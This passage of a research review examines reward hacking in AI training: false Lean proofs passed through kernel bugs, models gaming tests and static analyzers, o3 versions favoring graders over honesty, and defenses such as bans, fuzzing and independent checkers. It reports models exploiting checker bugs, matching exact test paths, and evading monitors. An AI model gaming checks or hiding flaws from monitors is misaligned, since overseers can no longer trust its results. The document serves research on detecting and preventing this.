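The dates are those of the release or report. The bugs differ in how much they help someone cheat. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug fixed on 22 July, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. That bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or models who may be dishonest. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean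 4.32.2* (2026), the bug fixed on 28 July did affect comparator.

The 28 July bug became widely known through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, written with AI assistance and without `sorry`. The model did not trick Kumar, who knowingly exploited the bug as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle, a proof checker Kumar had helped to write and verify.

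de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which a different programmer had written in a different language. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and Kumar's proof satisfied both. Someone had reported the nanoda bug shortly beforehand, and its author had already fixed it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report.

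In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through, and argued that storing complete proofs for rechecking wastes memory. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional bugs that OpenAI's system had found. This partly weakens Paulson's point, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists a later false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted, apparently because they shared a weakness.

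These episodes show that models can find kernel bugs when asked to, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would find one while training to prove theorems. Most of the bugs required metaprogramming, which ordinary proofs do not contain, so a model that can fill in only the body of a proof has little chance to stumble on them. The fault in DeepSeek's setup was easier to reach because ordinary proof commands were enough to trigger it. An agent that writes whole Lean files has more freedom, and it could find a bug while searching for any way to earn a reward, just as models do when asked to find one.

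Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that the worry about agents secretly exploiting Lean was so far theoretical. Breitner, one of Lean's developers, had seen no agent try it without explicit instructions, only "publicity stunts" arranged to look that way. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, seems to be a counterexample, since nobody asked it to use a fault in Lean. Breitner may be thinking only of kernel bugs, or of agents that plan an exploit. The three proofs in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's output do not show planning, and a model can learn to exploit a fault through reinforcement learning without planning to.

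### A wager on the next false proof

The consequences of a false proof have grown as mathematicians rely more on Lean to check AI results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. The post treats AI-written Lean code as an important signal only after further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers.

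In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts. The answer is yes if someone publishes such a proof within a year, and it claims a significant result and passes comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also spend time examining and discussing it, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement of the theorem.

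The person betting that this will happen has worked in formal methods and cybersecurity. They expect AI companies to train heavily on theorem proving because it offers automatic rewards, and they note that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. They suspect this may already have happened with Lean, since the public does not know whether OpenAI's models found all of their reported bugs during deliberate searches or found some while cheating in training. De Moura describes a deliberate search for the first batch, but the release notes for the later bugs don't cover how the search began. The bettor also notes that deliberately obscure code is very hard for people to read, and expects models to get better at writing it.

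Their opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, agrees with much of this and expects more kernel bugs and more models that cheat, but doubts that an exploit could survive two days of expert attention. Lean lets a programmer inspect a proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel will probably look wrong in at least one of them. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code and reruns it. Metaprograms that interfere with checking also tend to use distinctive commands, which a text search can find. To pass comparator, a proof must go through a plain data file that cannot run code, so experts can examine it safely.

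The Collatz disproof somewhat supports the second view. Three days passed between its publication and the bug report, longer than the wager's limit, but it is unclear how much of that time experts spent on it. Reviewers, including people who asked Claude to look at it, could tell that it was a cheat. Its claim was also so surprising that everyone had reason to be suspicious. Readers would probably be less suspicious of a false proof of something that most mathematicians already believe.

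A proof's size may matter more than an exploit's ingenuity. The second bettor concedes that an exploit would be harder to find inside an enormous proof, and that their argument does little to address misstated theorems. Both conditions are becoming more common. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines and another project has over 50 million. Experts can read the final statement of a famous theorem in a minute, but its meaning may depend on many definitions elsewhere in the code, and a kernel cannot detect a definition that is consistent but means the wrong thing.

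## Does the gaming of tests predict the gaming of analyzers?

Most evidence of reward hacking in coding concerns tests. A model can pass a weak test suite with a program that handles only the tested inputs, much as it can get a clean report from an analyzer that misses the program's flaw. A model that has learned only a trick for passing tests may be unable to use it against an analyzer, but a general habit of working toward whatever earns the reward would carry over. Researchers have found some signs of such a habit, though not in experiments with analyzers.

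### How often tests accept a wrong fix

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many coding tasks let a wrong solution pass. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs a reported problem in a real open-source project. Each task comes with tests and a reference fix. The audit had three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, received the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. Rajan asked it for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.
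2. The benchmark's own software ran the tests on the patches.
3. For patches that passed and were not simply copies of the reference fix, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan compared the results with those of the reference fix.

A task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs. One such patch supplied the right settings only for the exact file names in the test.

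The paper's first version, from June 2026, gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that three of the tasks had accepted only the correct fix. Some of the remaining patches may also be valid, since a problem can have more than one solution. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

These rates measure the opportunity to game tests. Rajan told the models to cheat and showed them part of the right answer, which a model in training would not see. Without that excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. Tests that can be gamed also don't necessarily do much damage in training. Rajan cites an experiment on basic Python problems in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

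To see what models do without such instructions, Rajan checked test-passing patches from public training data and a public leaderboard.

| Source of the patches | Passing patches checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, used to train a coding agent | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym, used to train another agent | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, training data from NVIDIA | 384 | 2.3% |
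| Leaderboard of the DeepSWE benchmark, five leading models | 1,344 | 0.9% |

Language models made all of these judgments, and the checks may have missed some wrong fixes. Many of the wrong fixes look like ordinary mistakes. Of the nine in Open-SWE-Traces, seven solved only part of the problem or broke something else. A few in SWE-smith are harder to explain as mistakes. One patch checked for the exact path that the test used, and another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. Models therefore sometimes game tests without being told to, but apparently much less often than they could.

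Analyzers also offer many opportunities for gaming, since CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the insecure cases in Le and colleagues' benchmark. The closest figure for how often models exploit them comes from the experiment with Semgrep's feedback, where 6% to 9% of alerts disappeared from programs that still worked and were still insecure. That figure also includes programs with unrelated flaws, so it separates gaming from mistakes no better than Rajan's does.

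### Static tools in the TRACE benchmark

Lists of known reward hacks also concentrate on tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a collection of 517 coding agent transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 and reviewed by three software engineers. Just over half contain reward hacks, which the researchers sort into 54 categories. The published definitions do not mention static analyzers, linters or type checkers, but a few categories are closely related.

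| Category | Definition | Connection to static tools |
|---|---|---|
| Type hint gaming | Adding complex type annotations without checking values at run time | The annotations make the code look more careful, but need not deceive a type checker |
| Compiler error parsing | Using error messages to work out a solution | Repair loops ask models to do this |
| String concatenation abuse | Building code as text and running it with `eval` | Many analyses cannot follow `eval`, but TRACE treats this as poor-quality code |

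TRACE cannot show how often models game static tools, because its transcripts are synthetic. Its purpose is to measure how well models recognize hacks. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. (The score combines missed hacks and false alarms.)

Models were much better at identifying manipulated tests than at identifying code written to inflate quality metrics. They often dismissed badly built solutions as poor engineering. They could easily do the same with a program that avoids an analyzer's warnings in an odd way, so gaming of analyzers may be more common than such lists suggest.

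### Do models learn to please graders in general?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one whose goal is to help them, so reward-seeking is hard to detect.

The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against the users'. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second when both are given coding tasks, the model is following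 the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might recognize a prompt that states them as a test and behave accordingly.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. The versions differed little in how they handled conflicts that did not involve the grader.

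A second experiment used a more serious conflict, in which breaking its explicit promise to be honest would let the model complete a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

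The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw the documents. Its behavior changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

The result most relevant to analyzers concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Versions trained to cheat on tests were far more responsive to the grader's preferences, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33 for the original. So learning to game tests can make a model more responsive to a grader in other ways. The method's standard measures concern coding style, which linters also check. But a model that writes comprehensions for a grader is doing what the grader is supposed to reward, whereas a model that hides a flaw from an analyzer satisfies the tool while defeating its purpose.

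Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3's training may differ from o3's in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with automated checks does not always produce reward-seeking.

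Variety in the training tasks might explain part of the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model.

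A simplified example shows why. Suppose training includes 10,000 rewarded attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there could contribute to all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick can contribute to at most 100, while a habit that works everywhere can still contribute to all 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at first.

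Adding type checkers and scanners to a test-based reward makes the training more varied, which could encourage a general habit of satisfying checkers. But legitimate coding skills also work across environments. Validating user input, for example, helps code pass both security tests and scanners. We can't tell from the prediction whether such skills or reward-seeking would spread faster.

### The case for transfer

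Tests and analyzers create the same basic incentive, because an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces whatever raises the score, whichever tool produced it. There is good evidence that models also game rewards other than tests. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to look for bad behavior in other models. Under two rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed environments, one of which involved a proxy metric.

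Models have also gamed static tools. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for code with no security findings, it wrote empty programs, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 apparently learned to exploit a bug in the software that checked its proofs. The open question is whether models learn to write working programs with flaws in the places an analyzer does not check.

The nearest parallel comes from research on monitors, which are automated checks, often second language models, that look for cheating in a record of a model's work. According to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026), penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Like a security scanner, the monitor contributes to the reward and has blind spots. But a monitor that reads text probably has different blind spots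 from an analyzer that traces data through code, and a model may find one set easier to discover than the other.

### The case against transfer

A test runs the program on particular inputs, and a program can pass by recognizing them. A model writing such a program needs to know only the inputs, which are often in a file it can read. An analyzer has no such inputs because it does not run the program. To exploit a gap in the analyzer, a model must already know about the gap or find it by chance.

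Rajan's results give this argument some support. Sonnet 5.5 hacked only 2 of the 62 tasks it attacked in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and only after reading the software that graded them. One of these hacks did involve a static checker. A Lean proof passed because it included a command that disabled the kernel's check.

But an agent may be able to get this information. Many analyzers are open source and publish their rules, so models have probably been trained on some of them. Højmark and colleagues also found versions of o3 searching for the grader or reading it in up to a third of samples on some evaluations. An analyzer's reports usually include the line and the rule, and if a rewrite makes the warning disappear, the agent learns something about what the analyzer can follow.

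A model also doesn't need to understand a gap for training to reinforce its use. If the model writes the flawed pattern often enough to earn rewards, training would make the pattern more common under the conditions for drift described earlier. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models write such patterns by chance, or tested whether they can predict which flaws a given analyzer will miss.

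Tests may also constrain the model, since a program has to work to earn full marks when the reward includes both tests and a scan. Yao and colleagues tested part of this premise and found that adding tests eliminated the empty programs. But tests can also favor a flawed program over a safe one, as the earlier worked example showed, and the held-out score of Le and colleagues' smaller model fell even though its reward included tests.

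A model that has learned to game tests may never need to exploit an analyzer's soundness gaps, because it is easier to write a comment that silences the warning. The model would then still be gaming the analyzer, but with suppression comments that a text search can find.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers have tested whether models game rewards other than tests, and whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to graders. None of the studies described here tested whether a model that games tests will also exploit an analyzer's gaps. One way to test this would be to train two copies of a model against the same analyzer, one of which has already learned to cheat on tests, and compare how many flaws the analyzer misses in their working programs.

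The method of Højmark and colleagues could also help show whether a model was aiming for the gaps. Researchers could teach two copies of a model that their graders use different scanners, with different blind spots. If each copy's flaws tended to fall into the blind spots of the scanner it had been taught about, the model would be using knowledge of the tools. Accidental drift would not produce that pattern, since neither copy would have been trained against either scanner.

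## What closes the gaps or makes them less rewarding?

Developers can leave a model fewer gaps to use, for example by banning escape hatches. They can also base the reward partly on other evidence, so that code with a flaw the analyzer misses no longer earns full reward. Researchers designed many of these defenses for human-written code, and few have tested them on a model in training.

### Banning escape hatches

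The easiest defense against marked gaps is to ban them. typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any* documents a lint rule that reports every `any` a programmer writes as a type in TypeScript code. It recommends `unknown` instead, which also accepts every value but requires the program to check what the value is before using it.

A search for the word `any` would miss values that get that type from a library, such as the result of `JSON.parse`. typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* therefore recommends further rules that check the types themselves and flag places where a program assigns, passes, returns or calls a value of type `any`. Another rule bans `@ts-ignore`, which silences errors on a line, and allows the similar `@ts-expect-error` only with a written explanation. Unlike `@ts-ignore`, `@ts-expect-error` causes an error once there is nothing left to suppress.

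Programmers can switch off these rules with another comment, as the guide acknowledges. That may be acceptable in a team whose reviewers read the comments, but an automatic reward needs a stricter setup. ESLint, which runs the rules, has an option to ignore such comments, and developers can keep its configuration where the model cannot edit it.

Rust has a stronger ban built in. According to Rust's documentation page on *forbid*, code cannot relax a rule set to `forbid`, and trying to do so stops compilation. Developers commonly use `forbid` to ban `unsafe` code. According to Rust's page on that rule, it covers `unsafe` blocks and a few other constructs that can cause undefined behavior if misused. The ban applies only to the package that declares it, so a library the package uses can still contain faulty unsafe code.

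Bans also reject some legitimate code. According to typescript-eslint, `any` may be necessary in projects only partly converted to TypeScript, with libraries that lack type information, and in code too complex for the type system. In *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word*, a Rust developer describes having to lift the ban on `unsafe` in a couple of files because a macro, a tool that generates code, had produced `unsafe` code there. A model that loses reward in such cases might drop the feature. In code translation, however, a check on `unsafe` removed nearly two-thirds of it from seven Rust projects without making more tests fail.

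Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so an unfinished proof or one that trusts compiled code adds an extra entry to the list. The check takes almost no effort and would have exposed the fault behind DeepSeek's invalid proofs. It cannot reveal a bug in the kernel or a theorem that states the wrong thing.

A ban works only if a program can recognize the banned code, so it cannot cover unmarked gaps. To ban the use of Java's array rule, for example, a tool would have to reject every assignment that treats an array of strings as an array of objects, and most of those are harmless. Nobody can write a rule against an unknown checker bug. Banning marked gaps also makes unmarked ones relatively more rewarding, so training could shift a model toward them.

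### Restricting the language

Developers can close some unmarked gaps by removing the language features that cause them. For example, SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for safety-critical software, restricts pointers with ownership rules similar to Rust's and forbids a program from changing data through one name while relying on it through another. Within the subset, SPARK's verifier can prove that a program never divides by zero or reads past the end of an array. Programmers can leave part of a program outside the subset, but they have to mark it, and the proof then relies on the contracts they wrote for that part.

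A subset of Java without reflection would exclude most existing Java programs, but keeping a model within a subset could be much easier when it writes a new program, since there is no existing code to convert.

Proofs also have drawbacks. SPARK's verifier, like Dafny's, passes logical formulas to automated solvers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how a change as trivial as renaming a variable can make such solvers fail on a program they had verified before. Amazon Web Services reported this problem in its Dafny projects. In training, it would add noise to the reward, because two equivalent programs could get different scores.

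### Letting the analyzer answer "cannot tell"

Many analyzers give the same clean report whether they have ruled out a defect or failed to follow the code. *Defensive Points-To Analysis* (Smaragdakis and Kastrinis, 2018) describes an analysis for Java that distinguishes these two cases. This is the "defensive" analysis mentioned in the first section. Like other points-to analyses, it works out which objects each variable may refer to.

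The usual soundness theorem covers only programs that avoid certain features. The defensive version covers nearly all programs but only some places in each one. For every program P and every run e, it guarantees that

e[Claim(P)] ∈ γ(Analysis(P))[Claim(P)]

Claim(P) is the set of places where the analysis makes a claim, and e[Claim(P)] is what happens at those places during the run. The right-hand side is everything the analysis predicts could happen there. The formula therefore means that nothing unpredicted happens at those places, but it doesn't cover the rest of the program.

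Consider this fragment:

```
y.item = new Order()
...
x = y.item
```

If the analysis can show that nothing between the two assignments changes `y.item`, it reports that `x` refers to the new order. If the program calls code in between that the analysis cannot read and that might reach the object, the analysis reports nothing about `x`. Every variable starts with an empty set of objects, which means its possible values are unknown. The analysis fills in a set only after accounting for every way an object could reach the variable.

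In the median program, the analysis gave an answer for 35.5% of variables. Including answers that hold only when particular callers invoke a function raises the figure to 45.6%. The answers were precise, averaging 1.03 possible objects per variable. The guarantee still depends on a few assumptions, such as that unknown code cannot change another function's local variables. The main version also assumes that programs protect shared data with locks, though dropping this assumption changed the results little.

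When an analysis is inconclusive for more than half of a program, developers must decide how much to reward an inconclusive result. Suppose an analyzer examines 100 programs. It proves 35 safe, correctly flags 15 as flawed, and is inconclusive on the other 50, of which 40 are safe and 10 are flawed.

| Reward for "cannot tell" | Flawed programs rewarded | Safe programs denied the reward |
|---|---|---|
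| Same as a pass | 10 | 0 |
| Same as a failure | 0 | 40 |
| Decided by a second check | Those the second check misses | Those the second check wrongly rejects |

Treating an analyzer's "cannot tell" as a pass brings the soundness gap back. Treating it as a failure would encourage the model to write code that the analyzer can follow, much as a restricted language does, but would also penalize many good programs. In training, Le and colleagues gave the full security reward to both of FALCON's separate verdicts, "uncertain" and "no evidence", because they expected false alarms to make the model over-defensive, but they did not measure that effect.

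There is some direct evidence that false alarms can lead a model to break working code. *SecReason* (2026) tests repair methods on 15 tasks without vulnerabilities, using deliberately faulty rules. Some rules flag code that every correct solution needs, such as any call to a hashing library in a hashing task. When the model received the warnings after finishing its program, it broke some working programs and used more tokens. The paper's own system, which delivers warnings while the model is still reasoning, was affected least. These results concern repair, and thousands of penalties for false alarms during training could have a larger effect.

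A second check takes time, so it makes sense to run one only where the analyzer's result is uncertain. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) trains a classifier to decide when to run one. The classifier can label each warning as real, dismiss it as a false alarm, or run a fuzzer on the code before deciding. Running the fuzzer deducts 5 points from the classifier's score, but the classifier gains up to 10 points if the fuzzer's result leads to the right answer. This system sorts warnings, but a similar approach could apply to code that an analyzer could not process.

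### Checking assumptions at run time

If an analyzer has to guess about code it cannot read, the running program can check the guess. Optix, a points-to analysis for Android apps, does this for the Android framework. Bastani, Clapp and colleagues (2017), in *Eventually Sound Points-To Analysis with Missing Code*, describe four steps:

1. Optix analyzes the app on the optimistic assumption that framework code without a description does nothing.
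2. It inserts checks into the app at places where a wrong assumption would show.
3. If a variable in the running app refers to an object that the analysis had not predicted, the check reports it.
4. Optix adds the new fact and repeats the analysis.

Suppose an app puts a private message into a list, takes it out again and sends it over the Internet. If Optix has no description of the list, it cannot connect the object that goes in with the one that comes out. The first time someone runs this part of the app, a check reports that the two are the same object. Repeating the analysis can then reveal the leak, even if the app did not send the message in that run.

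Bastani and colleagues call this "eventually sound". Any run that contradicts the analysis produces a report, and the number of reports is finite because an app has a finite number of variables and places that create objects. After the last report, the points-to analysis is sound for the app's own code, but nobody can tell which report is the last. In hour-long tests with random input, about 20% of the apps produced their last report in the final 1% of the test, so more errors probably remained.

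Recording every object's movements would be far too slow; one earlier tool made programs 20 times slower. Optix needs only one report from each run that contradicts the analysis, so it can skip most checks. Its overhead had a median of 4.3% across 62 apps, but exceeded 20% in five apps and reached about 50% in one. In a worst-case setting, with no handwritten descriptions of the framework, the median was 8.6% and the maximum 91.6%. Describing 10 or fewer framework methods brought the overhead of four of the five slowest apps below 20%.

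The checks made a security analysis much more useful. It found 3 suspicious flows of information with descriptions of only the most common framework classes, 39 after adding descriptions inferred from Optix's reports, and 125 with a full set of handwritten descriptions. The difference between 39 and 125 shows how much an hour of random input can miss.

In training, developers could run each generated program with such checks and withdraw the analyzer's clean report if one of its assumptions turned out to be wrong. This would penalize a flaw hidden by a soundness gap only if the training inputs reached it.

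### Adding independent checkers

A second checker helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. The chance that both miss a flaw is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Adding a second analyzer brings only a small improvement if it misses most of the same flaws as the first, and analyzers often have trouble with the same code. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) examined code changes within the tools' scope that kept a real vulnerability but escaped CodeQL. Of these, 74% also escaped an independently built analyzer, and 53% escaped all three analyzers tested. If one analyzer missed 20% of flaws and a second missed 74% of those, about 15% of flaws would escape both. If each missed 20% and their misses were unrelated, 4% would escape both. The overlap may differ for ordinary code.

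Combining analyzers increases false alarms. If two analyzers each flag 10% of good programs independently, a rule that rejects any program either one flags would reject 19% of the good ones.

Two checkers can also fail on the same input because of unrelated bugs, as happened when a false Lean proof passed both the kernel and a separate checker. This should be rare unless a person or an optimization process is searching for inputs that pass both.

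Combining different kinds of evidence probably helps more, as when Le and colleagues added FALCON to a static detector. Static and run-time checks have different weaknesses because static checks depend on modeling the code, while run-time checks depend on finding the right input.

Disagreement between checkers can also help reveal errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, reports that when language-model judges disagreed about an answer to a mathematics problem, the answer was usually wrong. Developers could withhold the reward in such cases or have a person review them. Disagreement can't reveal flaws that every checker misses.

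Developers can also keep one tool out of the reward and use it only for measurement. If the training tool's findings fall much faster than the held-out tool's, the model may be learning to satisfy one tool rather than to write secure code. A held-out analyzer with the same gaps as the training tool would not reveal this, so security tests or manual inspection make a better held-out measure. Even a small inspection can reveal an analyzer's errors. Researchers inspected 40 programs for *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* and found three CodeQL errors, two of which were missed flaws. An earlier inspection of the CodeQL queries behind the same benchmark found one false alarm and one missed flaw, and CodeQL's developers fixed both. However, a held-out tool cannot improve the model directly, and if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it,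 they are optimizing against it too.

### Testing the checker before training

Fuzzing a checker before training can reveal faults that a model could otherwise earn reward from. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tries this on reward checkers for answers to arithmetic problems, requests that a model sends to other software, and short Python functions. Ray wrote a deliberately faulty version and a stricter version of each checker, generated many wrong answers and some correct ones, and recorded where the two versions disagreed.

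| Checker | Wrong answers accepted by the faulty version | Wrong answers accepted by the strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | 0% |
| Software requests | 87% | 0% |
| Python functions | 56% | 0% |

Ray then added the stricter checks one at a time to see which mattered most. For Python functions, checking only the return value, instead of also accepting printed text, cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 55% to 26%. Adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

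Ray imitated training with two simple search methods that choose among ready-made answers and favor those that score well. With the faulty arithmetic checker, both ended with rewards of about 0.97, although only 15% to 17% of the chosen answers were correct. Reward and correctness matched exactly with the strict checker, but this was inevitable because Ray also used that checker to measure correctness.

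The study shows that the method can find faults, but Ray had planted most of them. Existing software did better. An open-source mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A checker for software requests accepted none of 80 wrong ones, but only because it could not parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many cases a checker could process along with its error rate. The same advice would apply to the Semgrep runs described earlier, which reported success even when Semgrep had not parsed parts of the code. Ray did not train a neural network or test a static security analyzer.

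Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the training experiment that Rajan's audit of coding tasks had called for. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each of a set of basic Python problems from an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang then counted the solutions that passed the problem's original tests, about three per problem, but failed a set of about 105 additional ones. These counts predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

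Better tests made the reward more accurate but did not noticeably improve the model. After 400 training steps, models rewarded by the additional tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out problems than models rewarded by the original ones, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 points, and at least 48% of the programs behind this inflation were actually wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Larger models and longer training might give a different result.

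The same audit would work for a security analyzer. Developers could sample programs from the untrained model, keep those with clean reports, and use security tests or expert review to look for flaws the analyzer missed. This would give the starting share of hidden-unsafe programs, which strongly affects how far a model drifts.

### Fuzzing static analyzers

Researchers have fuzzed static analyzers for years. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2018) describes a tool that takes a correct C program and inserts a claim, for example that a variable never equals 13 at a certain point. Several analyzers then try to prove or refute the claim. If most of them find that it can fail but one reports it as safe, that one probably has a soundness gap. CBMC, one of the analyzers, normally reports only violations that can really occur,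 so any analyzer that contradicts such a report must be wrong.

The researchers tested six analyzers on about 26,000 programs and found soundness or precision problems in four. In one program, a loop counted from 0 to 100,000, but the analyzer SMACK reported that the counter never equaled 13. SMACK's developers explained that it replaced large numbers with smaller ones, in this case 10, to save time on the benchmarks of a verification competition. By optimizing for the benchmarks, they had created a soundness gap. CBMC ran out of time on the same program and returned "unknown", which was sound.

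A majority vote cannot expose a gap that most analyzers share. *StaAgent* (2025) avoids the vote by comparing an analyzer with itself. Language models write a small program that breaks one of the analyzer's rules, then write variants that should get the same verdict. If the verdict changes, the rule may be faulty. The method found 22 faults of one type and 6 of another in SpotBugs, a bug finder for Java, more than in any other analyzer tested. It also raises false alarms, because a model sometimes accidentally fixes the defect while rewriting the program.

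Fuzzing does not guarantee that the remaining code is correct. Donaldson, who has worked on both verification and fuzzing, points out that the number of bugs found depends as much on the software's reliability as on the fuzzer's quality. Fuzzing also finds bugs more readily than missing rules, which caused many of the scanners' misses. No published study seems to have tested whether fuzzing a security analyzer before training makes the trained model's code safer.

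### The defenses compared

| Defense | Gaps it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on escape hatches | Marked gaps | Removed nearly two-thirds of `unsafe` code from seven translated projects without more test failures | Rejects some justified uses |
| Axiom listings in Lean | Unfinished proofs and proofs that trust compiled code | Would have exposed DeepSeek's invalid proofs | Almost none |
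| Restricted languages such as SPARK | Features that are hard to analyze, marked or not | Established in safety-critical software, but untested as a training reward | Excludes most existing code |
| A "cannot tell" answer | Code that the analyzer cannot follow | Sound answers for 35.5% to 45.6% of variables in the median Java program | Leaves much of a program undecided |
| Run-time checks | Wrong assumptions about missing code | 39 suspicious flows found instead of 3 | Median overhead of 4.3%, maximum about 50% |
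| A second static analyzer | Gaps that the two tools do not share | Analyzers often miss the same flaws | More false alarms |
| A check that runs the code | Flaws that its inputs can trigger | Raised held-out scores in training | Time, and the need to find revealing inputs |
| Auditing the reward before training | Wrong programs that the untrained model already writes | Predicted where tests would reward wrong programs, but fixing them barely changed a small model | Needs a more reliable check for comparison |
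| Fuzzing the analyzer | Bugs in the analyzer | Found problems in four of six analyzers | Developer time, with no guarantee that all bugs are found |
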